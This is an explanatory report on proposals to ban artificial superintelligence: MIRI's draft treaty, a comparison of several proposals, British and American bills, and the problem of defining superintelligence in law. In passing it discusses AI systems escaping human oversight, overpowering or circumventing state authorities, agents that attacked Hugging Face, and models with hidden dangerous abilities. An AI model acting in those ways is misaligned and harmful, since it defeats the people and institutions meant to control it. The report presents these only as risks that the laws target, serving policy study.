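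The first three of the draft treaty's fifteen articles state its purpose, define its terms and set up its governing bodies. Articles IV to VII limit training runs and put AI chips under supervision. Articles VIII and IX restrict research, and Articles X to XII deal with intelligence-gathering, disputes and action against violators, including force as a last resort. The final three cover technical reviews, amendments and withdrawal.

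Article I forbids parties to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence" and requires them to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. This is a plain rule of conduct, but the parties must also not engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI".

The addition is there mainly because nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes superintelligent. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a company could create a superintelligence in a training run it believed to be harmless. Scher and colleagues compare their draft with the international protocol on blinding laser weapons. States that join the protocol may not use such weapons or transfer them to others, but its wording does not prohibit testing them or making one by mistake.

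Scher and colleagues also think that a ban on superintelligence could not survive a single failure, because they consider one superintelligence as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. By this reasoning, a superintelligence treaty with the same record would be useless.

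A model that could automate AI research would also be a problem, even if it was not yet superintelligent. Inspectors would have to monitor what people used it for as well as what they trained, which would be much more intrusive. The draft is therefore meant to stop progress before AI reaches that level.

Article I only covers activities that advance towards ASI "as described in this Agreement", so a state that accused another would have to point to the limits in the later articles. However, the treaty's technical staff can change those limits by redrawing the boundaries of restricted research. Article II also removes the need to prove intent, because the parties will assume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in violation of the training limits is aiming for superintelligence.

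The draft would forbid a great deal of harmless work, because most of the training runs above its limit would never have produced a superintelligence. This is an extreme case of Kaplow's point about rules. Whether it is reasonable to forbid so much depends on how likely a superintelligence is to appear without warning.

### Who would run it and what it would allow

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a decision. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council could adopt amendments. Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement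 by citing the two countries' dominance in AI and the need for quick decisions. Other governments may find it hard to accept, although the Council could admit more members later.

Taiwan poses a special difficulty because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under a separate agreement.

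People could go on using existing AI. Companies could keep their chips and run old models on them under supervision, and factories could make new chips if inspectors could track them. Small training runs would need no permission, while American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve medium-sized ones. The technical body could exempt safe projects, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even from the ban on large runs. That ban would have prohibited some models that companies were already training in 2025.

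The agreement might have to last for decades. According to the draft's commentary, a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher warned that racing ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems.

Some researchers hope that a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could do the research needed to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues reply that the first such systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may already be dangerous. People would also need a way to get useful work out of systems they could not fully trust. These are good reasons not to rely on automated research, but they don't show that the plan would fail, since some systems might be able to help while still being weak enough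 to control.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who decides | What it still allows | What would lift the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Large new training runs | Governments, by agreement | Smaller runs; perhaps AI for biology | Not stated |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | Advanced AI outside one laboratory | The consortium's member states | Narrow AI; work inside the laboratory | Proof of safety, one step at a time |
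| Miotti, November 2023 | Systems above a compute limit; human-level AI and ASI | Member states, later an agency | Smaller systems, some under regulation | The agency's "compelling evidence" of safety |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Superintelligence and some steps towards it | National regulators, then international bodies | AI that stays within the limits | No fixed test; 20 years to develop the science |
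| Aguirre, 2025 | AI that is highly intelligent, general and autonomous | Governments | AI tools | International agreement to raise the limits |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Work towards superintelligence | States in a treaty | Computing under supervision | No formal test |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | Other AI | At least scientific consensus and public buy-in |
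| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research | The United States and China | Existing models, small runs, specialised AI | An amendment that both countries accept |

### What would end a ban

A permanent ban has no provision for lifting it. A time-limited ban ends on a set date whether or not anything has become safer, as the six-month pause would have done. A conditional ban ends only when a stated condition is met, however long that takes. None of the eight proposals sets an expiry date, and most are conditional, though some of the conditions are very loose.

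Article XV gives the MIRI draft "unlimited duration", which means that it has no expiry date, not that the ban must be permanent. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same clause. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment-related problems and agree that their methods work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. These suggestions appear in their explanation of the agreement, not in its articles, which would let the United States and China end the ban whenever they both wanted to.

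It is also unclear how researchers could build such a record. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, when people might no longer be able to recover from a failure. If they are right, years of success with weaker systems would provide little evidence about superintelligence. The ban would stop researchers from training stronger systems to find out, so the consensus would have to depend heavily on theory.

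The Statement's demand for scientific consensus has similar problems. The signatories did not say who would certify it. A treaty body could appoint a panel, national academies could vote, or somebody could survey researchers, and the result would depend on the method and on who counted as an expert. Company researchers know the most about the newest systems but also have the most to gain from a favourable answer. The experts would also have to predict that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which depends both on having a sound safety technique and on the builders and their supervisors making sure it is used, since a company might skip it to save time.

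This condition brings back a probability judgment. Requiring scientists to be certain would set a zero-risk standard, and the ban would probably never end. Otherwise, somebody would have to name an acceptable risk, which would work as a cap. Suppose consensus meant 90% of researchers putting the chance of catastrophe below 1%. In the pooled 2024 answers to AI Impacts, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from future AI at 10% or more, so at most 49% could have put it below 1%. The survey did not cover a particular design with particular safeguards, but it does show how far apart researchers are.

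Even so, the condition differs from an ordinary probability cap, which would let a developer with a favourable estimate go ahead while half the field thought the project reckless. Under the Statement, such disagreement keeps the ban in place, so those who want to build superintelligence have to persuade the others. The signatories also treat consensus and buy-in as a minimum, so governments could keep the ban even after both conditions were met.

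People might reject a superintelligence that scientists considered safe because they expected it to take their jobs or their say in how they are governed, so public buy-in would not measure safety. The Future of Life Institute lists economic obsolescence and loss of freedom among its concerns. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent".

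It is hard to say what would count as that consent. A parliamentary vote or national referendum would exclude people in other countries, who would bear the same risk. A worldwide poll could include them, but its result would depend on the wording. The MIRI draft does not require such consent, so two governments, one of which does not hold competitive national elections, could agree to end its ban.

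## Bans drafted as criminal law in Britain and the United States

In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Neither bill includes a condition for lifting the ban, so each ban would last until a later legislature repealed it. A criminal law has to specify what a defendant must have done and what they must have known or intended, details that the Statement on Superintelligence could leave to others.

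### How the British bill reached Parliament

In November 2025 a British minister, Baroness Lloyd, said in a written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that existing rules already regulate AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A month later, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for still not introducing a bill on advanced AI, and argued that such a bill should make pursuing superintelligence illegal.

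ControlAI then wrote a bill of its own with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, without government sponsorship. Sobel had already proposed an AI "kill switch" in an earlier amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes his view that a superintelligence beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that he described it in the Commons as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

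The clause numbers and penalties that follow come from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 42-clause draft from May 2026. Its wording changed slightly before September. The draft refers to a superintelligence's "capabilities" to defeat the authorities, while Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the introduced bill as saying "capability". Other provisions may have changed too.

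### Building superintelligence on purpose

Clause 7 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligence. Prosecutors would not have to show that the defendant succeeded or even came close. The draft also counts some work well short of superintelligence, such as automating AI research, as facilitating its development.

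Clause 7(3) makes this a conduct rule. A developer charged with the intentional offence cannot defend itself by showing that it hoped to produce benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was an offshoot of other research. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up founded in 2024, says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. If it did that work in Britain, neither its good intentions nor its safety research would be a defence. A stronger argument would be that a safe system falls outside the bill's definition, which covers AI able to damage national security by overpowering the authorities.

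However, clause 7(3) applies only to the intentional offence, and it excludes only safety arrangements that the law does not require. After a conviction, clause 17 requires the judge to consider any steps the defendant took to limit the risk, so a careful developer could receive a shorter sentence than a careless one.

This offence depends on purpose, so it is easiest to prove against companies that are open about their plans. If a company announced that it was building superintelligence, the announcement would be strong evidence of its purpose, but a competitor could train the same model and describe it as an office assistant. If the bill became law, companies would presumably stop announcing such plans, and prosecutors would need internal documents or a different charge.

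Clause 9 applies only to people who intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligence, including one that somebody else built. English courts normally presume that a crime requires the defendant to know the facts that make the act criminal, so an operator who never checked what a system could do might not be guilty under this clause. None of these offences exempts the armed forces or the rest of the government.

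### A developer who crosses the line by accident

Clause 7 also makes it a crime to act with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing a superintelligence. Under clause 8, the work must have carried a "substantial risk" of producing a superintelligence or helping to produce one. The defendant must also have either failed to consider that risk properly or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped.

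Unlike a pure conduct rule, this offence depends on a probability, that of creating a superintelligence rather than of causing a catastrophe. A developer could argue that its training run was very unlikely to produce a superintelligence, but not that the superintelligence would probably have been harmless. The draft gives no number for "substantial", so juries would have to decide whether, say, a 1% chance is enough.

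Suppose a company in Manchester trains a model to write and repair software. Tests then show that the model has also become much better at breaking into computer networks by itself. The company did not design the training to produce this ability, so the intentional offence would be hard to prove. But hacking is on the draft's list of dangerous skills, and clause 8 presumes a substantial risk whenever someone's work leads to a material improvement in one of them.

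The company's guilt would then depend on how it had behaved. The draft requires the government to prescribe precautions, such as removing dangerous material from training data. If the company had skipped a relevant precaution, the court could find it reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary. If it had taken them all, the court would still ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. Any further precautions would count only if they made a superintelligence less likely to emerge. A sealed building to contain one would not help the defence, because it would limit the danger only once a superintelligence existed.

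The managers would be in a much worse position if they had received the test results halfway through training and carried on. Clause 8 requires courts to consider any failure to act on warnings. Under clause 10, the company would also commit the offence again each day it continued.

The presumption of risk makes a defendant's position depend partly on luck. If one laboratory's training run had a 2% chance of causing a jump in hacking ability and another's had a 40% chance, but the jump happened only at the first, the court would presume a substantial risk only in the first laboratory's case, even though the second had taken a risk 20 times as large. Prosecutors could still charge the second laboratory, but they would have to prove the risk themselves. The presumption's practical advantage is that a test result is much easier to prove than a probability. It would also apply to many developers.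 Anyone who trained a model in Britain that had GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills would probably trigger it.

A company that discovers it has made something dangerous has a strong reason to hide it if its directors could go to prison for life. Clause 23 therefore requires the government to protect people who report accidents, provided they had taken prescribed measures to avoid committing an offence. An offender who informs on another before coming under investigation could also receive a lighter penalty. The government would have six months after the bill became law to set up this scheme, but the offences would take effect after three. For up to three months, developers could face prosecution without knowing what protection they would get for coming forward.

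### Penalties and territorial reach

An individual convicted of any of these offences could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 uses the same two figures. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above £180 million, so a company with a turnover of £20 billion could pay up to £2 billion. The court could add up to 5% of that company's average daily turnover, or about £2.7 million, for each day the offence continued.

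Clause 22 extends liability to anyone who shares responsibility for another person's offence or takes part in activities that contribute to it. In principle this could include a technician who maintains a data centre's cooling system. An individual has a defence only if they can show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected what the company was doing and stayed would probably fail to show that they could not reasonably have known.

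After a conviction, the court must also confiscate anything relevant to the crime that the defendant used or produced in committing it, including trained models, datasets, source code and hardware. It must then order them destroyed unless investigators need them. The draft makes no exception for scientists who want to study a dangerous model, or for equipment that belongs to someone else. Read literally, it could require a court to destroy chips that a cloud company had rented to the defendant in good faith.

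Some of the drafting is careless. Clause 13(9) makes it an offence to ignore the prescribed precautions, but clause 20 attaches the penalty to clause 13(7), which sets out one of the government's duties. Parliament could easily correct this.

Severe punishments do little good once a superintelligence has escaped control, so they have to deter people beforehand. They may not deter a developer who expects superintelligence to bring enormous wealth, or who believes that a rival will build it anyway. Offences that apply early, such as facilitation and recklessness, are therefore more useful than the offence of operating a finished system. The home secretary could also order a company to stop an activity without waiting for a trial.

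The offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom. Under clause 38, an activity counts as British if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work takes place there. London-based Google DeepMind could not avoid the law by renting computers in Texas while its London staff designed and supervised the training. A foreign executive who directed work in Britain could also be guilty. But a company that did everything abroad would commit no offence, even if its superintelligence later threatened Britain, which is why the bill would also oblige the government to seek an international ban.

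### The American ban and the separate pause

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

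The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, seem to have narrowed the ban over three weeks in September. Their summary from early that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that merely matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September their press release, which Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

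The American bill would forbid developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Casar also pointed to a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, so the bill would also cover some dangerous narrow models.

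The bill combines the permanent ban with a temporary pause on other advanced AI systems, which it identifies mainly by training compute. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Without an exception, the rule against modification would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a security flaw.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Neither condition directly requires scientific progress on controlling AI. A president who disliked the law could shorten the pause by quickly approving weak rules, and a slow-moving administration could unintentionally prolong it for years by leaving posts empty.

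After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to develop or distribute advanced models, and its approval before deploying them. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or shut it down. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would therefore prohibit developing superintelligence and license advanced AI below that level case by case.

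Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a maximum that the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their permission to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. They could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Dissolution could be a harsher punishment than the British fine, since a rich company could survive losing a tenth of its annual turnover.

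### How much a defendant must know

Both bills punish recklessness, but the word may mean different things in them. American criminal courts usually take it to mean consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. On that reading, prosecutors would have to prove that an executive knew about the danger. The British draft also covers a developer who never gave the risk proper thought, if a reasonable expert would have. English law used a similar test for criminal damage until 2003, when the House of Lords abandoned it in a case about two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers. The judges thought it unfair to convict children of recklessness over a risk they had not noticed. This objection is weaker for an AI company, because it can afford to hire people to look for risks and the draft judges developers by their own expertise and resources.

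| | British draft, May 2026 | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Acts forbidden | Developing, facilitating, deploying or operating superintelligence | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence |
| State of mind | Intention or recklessness for development; intention for deployment and operation | Recklessness is enough for prison |
| Who could go to prison | Anyone who takes part, subject to a defence | Certain company decision-makers and people acting independently |
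| Maximum prison term | Life | 20 years |
| Maximum penalty for a company | £18 million or 10% of turnover, plus daily fines | Dissolution |
| General pause on advanced AI | None | Until the new department is staffed and has issued rules |

The American approach seems safer for ordinary employees. Tom's Guide describes the prison terms as applying to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals", while The Standard mentions a ten-year ban from the AI industry for others. The British draft would require junior staff to show that they did not know what they were helping to build. That might encourage them to ask questions and report their employers, but it could also discourage people from taking AI safety jobs at the same companies.

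### Opposition in Britain

The British government declined to support the bill on the day it was introduced, though it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

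Baroness Lloyd's earlier answer suggests one reason: Britain already has laws that apply to AI. But those laws mostly govern how people use it, and none forbids building a superintelligence. A better argument against the bill is that Parliament could take narrower measures, such as restricting models that are good at hacking, without first defining superintelligence. Sobel argues that superintelligence is itself a threat to national security and that recent incidents were "an early warning shot". He wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. He counts more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules on the most powerful AI, although that support does not commit them to a ban.

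The Commons set the bill's second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November 2026. Private members' bills often get no debate on these Fridays, and a single MP can then block one by objecting. According to Pinsent Masons, such bills very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out that campaigners often use them to draw attention to an issue.

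### Opposition in the United States

Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence". He also announced that official documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so he may have meant AI in general. Casar nevertheless treated the remark as support for the technology his bill would ban. Trump's policy conflicts with the bill either way, because his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, which the bill would require.

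Critics say that slowing American companies would make the country less competitive. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar answers that the United States should seek international agreements, as it did during the Cold War. But the bill would begin the pause at home before any such agreement existed, so his answer does not fully address critics' fear that China would continue. Sanders tells those who call him an alarmist that he would rather be one than be "asleep at the wheel".

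The sponsors also say that they are only holding the companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would stop or pause if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. These statements support the temporary pause better than the permanent ban, because the companies promised to stop only while safeguards were missing.

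OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had not commented on the proposal when NDTV Profit published *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* in September. But Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Speaking for himself, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, also endorsed a ban, though only "for the foreseeable future", while the bill's ban is permanent.

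Both American bills were still in committee after the November 2026 elections, the House bill in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Democrats won both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the House bill's original sponsors, has since called for her party to put the ban and the pause at the top of its agenda from the first day.

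A Democratic majority would make hearings and a vote more likely, but the current bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

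## How to define superintelligence in law

Courts can enforce a ban on superintelligence only if they can recognise a superintelligence, or at least an attempt to build one. Legislators have tried comparative definitions, which measure an AI system against human beings, and effect-based definitions, which describe what the system could do to a state or to humanity. The British draft uses only an effect-based definition. The American bill uses one of each and would ban any system that met either.

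### Definitions that compare AI with humans

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The Statement on Superintelligence similarly describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

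The American bill requires much less than Bostrom's definition. Its comparative test covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system slightly better than people at 60% of mental work would meet this test but not Bostrom's.

A court would also have to decide which humans to use for the comparison. Suppose a model is tested on 100 kinds of mental work and beats the average adult at 80, a typical professional at 45 and the best human at 10. It exceeds human performance in most domains if "human" means the average adult, but not if it means a typical professional. How to divide mental work into domains is just as uncertain. Counting each branch of mathematics separately and all of nursing as one domain would put most AI systems ahead of humans in a larger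 share of domains than doing the opposite.

The sponsors narrowed this test in September. On September 3, Sanders and Casar wrote "match or exceed" and "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their September 23 announcement, in Orlando Advocate, changed these to "exceeds" and "most domains". The bill text, as Stan describes it, follows the later version but restores "or tasks".

Only the earlier wording would ban an AI that was exactly as good as a competent professional at every office job, because it would match people without exceeding them. The same is true of an AI that far outperformed people in 30 domains out of 100 and was useless in the rest, if a court considered 30 a broad range. The earlier wording also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level, a phrase missing from the later announcement.

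These differences could already matter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the earlier summary appeared, according to Axios. If Astra is AGI, as the company's president suggested it might be, the sponsors' first wording would probably have banned it. The later wording would be less likely to ban it, since a system can reach human level without exceeding it.

Legislators can narrow a comparative definition by adding conditions. According to Congress Docket's summary, S. 2938, an American bill from 2025, defined superintelligence as a system that outperforms humans across domains, operates autonomously over the long term and can modify itself. This definition would exclude a system that only answers questions, however capable, and a dangerous system that lacked one of these features.

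### Definitions based on what AI could do

Clause 3 of ControlAI's British draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously harm British national security by overcoming the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The clause does not mention the system's intelligence, but requires that it be able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" these bodies.

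The American bill's takeover test is more demanding. It covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The early September summary gave "overthrowing or undermining" the US government as an example of disempowerment, but the later announcement mentions only overthrowing it. This is a large change because an effective disinformation campaign could undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

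Effect-based definitions are attractive because people fear superintelligence for what it might do, and a system that could defeat an army would be dangerous regardless of its other abilities. These definitions can therefore cover systems that nobody would ordinarily call superintelligent. For example, software that directed a drone swarm well enough to defeat the British Army could meet clause 3 even if it could do nothing else.

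The word "circumvent" makes the British definition especially broad. A criminal who hides from the police circumvents them, and an AI that steals money online and hides the evidence arguably does the same. Prosecutors would still have to show that this ability could seriously damage national security. A court might also consider the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" when interpreting the definition. Lord Hoffmann said in *MacDonald v Dextra Accessories* (2005) that where a statutory definition is ambiguous, Parliament's choice of the defined term may help to explain it. A judge who followed him would hesitate to call an AI a superintelligence just because it was good at fraud.

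An earlier British proposal, Sobel's "kill switch" amendment, was narrower. According to ControlAI, a system qualified as a superintelligence only if it could compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Clause 3 requires only one of its listed capabilities and does not mention autonomy, so it could also cover an AI that helped a group of officers stage a coup. Prohibiting such an AI is sensible, but it poses a different danger from one that escapes everyone's control.

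### Five hard cases

The definitions give different answers for systems that exist or that somebody could plausibly build:

| System | Bostrom and the Statement | American comparative test | American takeover test | British clause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman only in mathematics | No | No | Very unlikely | Possible, if it could break state encryption |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Depends on which humans and domains count | Probably not | Arguable, because of its hacking skills |
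| A thousand ordinary agents working together | Depends on whether they are one system | Depends on whether they are one system | Only if the group could take over | Only if the group could defeat or evade the authorities |
| A model that is dangerous only with tools | Depends on whether tools raise its general ability | Depends on whether tools raise its general ability | Yes, once it has tools that make a takeover possible | Yes, once its tools make it dangerous enough |
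| A model with an ability nobody has elicited | Yes, if the hidden ability is broad enough | Uncertain, if a court counts only performance shown so far | Yes, if the ability is sufficient | Yes, if the ability is sufficient |

The mathematical system is the easiest case for a comparative definition, because mathematics is only one domain, not most of them. The case is harder under clause 3, because common forms of encryption depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A system that found a fast solution might expose the secrets of the intelligence services. Somebody would have to use the solution, but clause 3 does not require the AI to act alone.

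A model can fail at some tasks that a competent intern can do and still outperform people at most tasks, which is all the comparative test requires. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026), a blog post, cites such failures in even the best models to claim that no current model meets the American definition, but they don't establish this. Astra's weak score on automating workflows is better evidence that it falls short, although a fair comparison would also need people's scores on the same test. Under clause 3, a prosecutor could point out that OpenAI itself rates Astra as able to break into well-defended systems largely unaided.

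Ganglani also suggests that a narrow model able to design a pathogen would arguably meet the American takeover test. This seems doubtful under the wording Stan reports, because the ability to design a pathogen does not show that a system could plan and carry out the rest of the attack.

It is unclear whether a group of agents counts as one system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things together that perhaps none of them could have done alone. Bostrom allowed for a "collective superintelligence" made up of many lesser minds. But a company of a thousand office workers also outperforms any single person without being considered superhuman, so a definition that compares AI with humans would have to say whether to compare the group with one person or a thousand. Clause 2 of the British draft defines an AI system by its ability to adapt in ways its developers did not fully specify, which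 could describe one agent or the whole group. Effect-based definitions work better here because a court can ask what the group could do. However, the company that made the model may not know how many copies its customers will link together.

Tools make it hard to decide who built the superintelligence. A model that can only write text might become far more dangerous once a customer connects it to a web browser, a bank account and a laboratory. The test in Clause 3 is what a system "can" do, so the customer's combined system could be illegal even though the model alone was not. The customer could then be guilty of developing it, and the original developer might be guilty of recklessness if the danger was foreseeable. The British draft is more precise about tools in its definition of dangerous skills such as hacking. Under that definition, a system still has such a skill "independently" if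 people merely give it resources or access, or carry out its instructions.

A hidden ability is the worst case for any definition. A model could meet clause 3 for months before anyone found the right way to prompt it, and its developer could not have known that it was breaking the rule. The fault requirement for the development offences would protect a developer that had tested the model properly, but it would not make the model safer.

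### Why there is no natural line

AI systems usually improve in small steps, and no single step seems to turn an ordinary system into a superintelligence. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one more grain never seems to make a heap, yet a million grains can be one.

The same reasoning applies to a series of AI models. Let model 0 be a spam filter, and let each later model be very slightly more capable than the one before, up to a model N that greatly outperforms everybody at everything:

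1. Model 0 is not a superintelligence.
2. If model n is not a superintelligence, neither is model n + 1.
3. Therefore, model N is not a superintelligence.

The conclusion is false, so something must be wrong with the premises. Most philosophers reject some version of the second, but they disagree about how it fails. Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. Supervaluationists, who follow work by Kit Fine, hold that there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and that a word definitely applies only if it applies under all of them. On either view, engineers could not find the boundary of "superintelligence" by measuring models more carefully. The word still has meaning on both views, because the spam filter and model N remain clear cases.

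Legislators often deal with vagueness by choosing a number, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour or an age of majority of 18. The exact number is arbitrary, but these laws work because speed and age have agreed units that are easy to measure, and because it matters little if the line is slightly in the wrong place. Intelligence has no such unit, and a line set slightly too high could allow a catastrophe.

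Parliament could define superintelligence by a benchmark score, but it would also have to fix the test conditions, which can change the score as much as they did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Developers could train their models to score just under a published limit, and the test would soon be out of date. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* makes the related point that regulators would have to decide when improvement across a broad enough range of abilities becomes unacceptable.

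Criminal law also uses vague terms successfully. British law defines dangerous driving partly as driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and leaves the jury to decide what that means. Jurors can do this because most of them have seen a lot of driving, and judges can look at thousands of earlier cases. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence, so jurors would depend on expert witnesses who disagree.

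### Fair notice

A vague ban may also be unfair to defendants. Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, American courts can strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors too little guidance.

The doctrine does not require perfect precision. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), a criminal antitrust case, Justice Holmes observed that people's fate often depends on whether they judge a question of degree correctly. Courts tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can take legal advice or ask a regulator, but are stricter when the penalty is prison. A defendant whose conduct plainly falls under a law generally can't object that the law is vague when applied to someone else. A company that had knowingly built a system far better than every expert at everything would therefore have a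 weak case.

The American takeover test looks more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that gave longer sentences to repeat offenders whose earlier crimes involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical crime of that kind and estimate its danger. The Court said it did not doubt that most laws are constitutional when they apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A trial over the takeover test would concern a real AI system, but the jury would have to imagine an attack that had never happened.

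British judges apply a similar principle, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), Lord Bingham said that nobody should be punished under a law unless it is clear enough for them to know what it forbids before they act. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains the same requirement. If an Act is too unclear, judges can interpret it narrowly, or declare it incompatible with the Convention and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

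European case law suggests that the British definition might survive a challenge for vagueness. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines without a pharmacist's licence complained that the legal definition of a medicine was unclear. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint, partly because it expected people in business to take special care over the legal risks of their work. The same reasoning could apply to AI companies, which can afford legal advice.

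Legal advice can't give a developer every fact it needs, though. Clause 3 depends on how well the state can defend itself, and much of that is secret. A developer might know what its model can do and still not know whether the intelligence services could stop it. The same model could also become a superintelligence under this clause because the government cut its cybersecurity budget, or cease to be one because the government repaired its networks. A definition that compares the model with humans avoids both problems, since human abilities are public and change slowly.

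Donald Trump has decided to call all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is a smaller complication, since courts would follow the definition in the bill, but the word's ordinary meaning would be less useful for resolving doubts.

### Whether the American bill already covers AI in use

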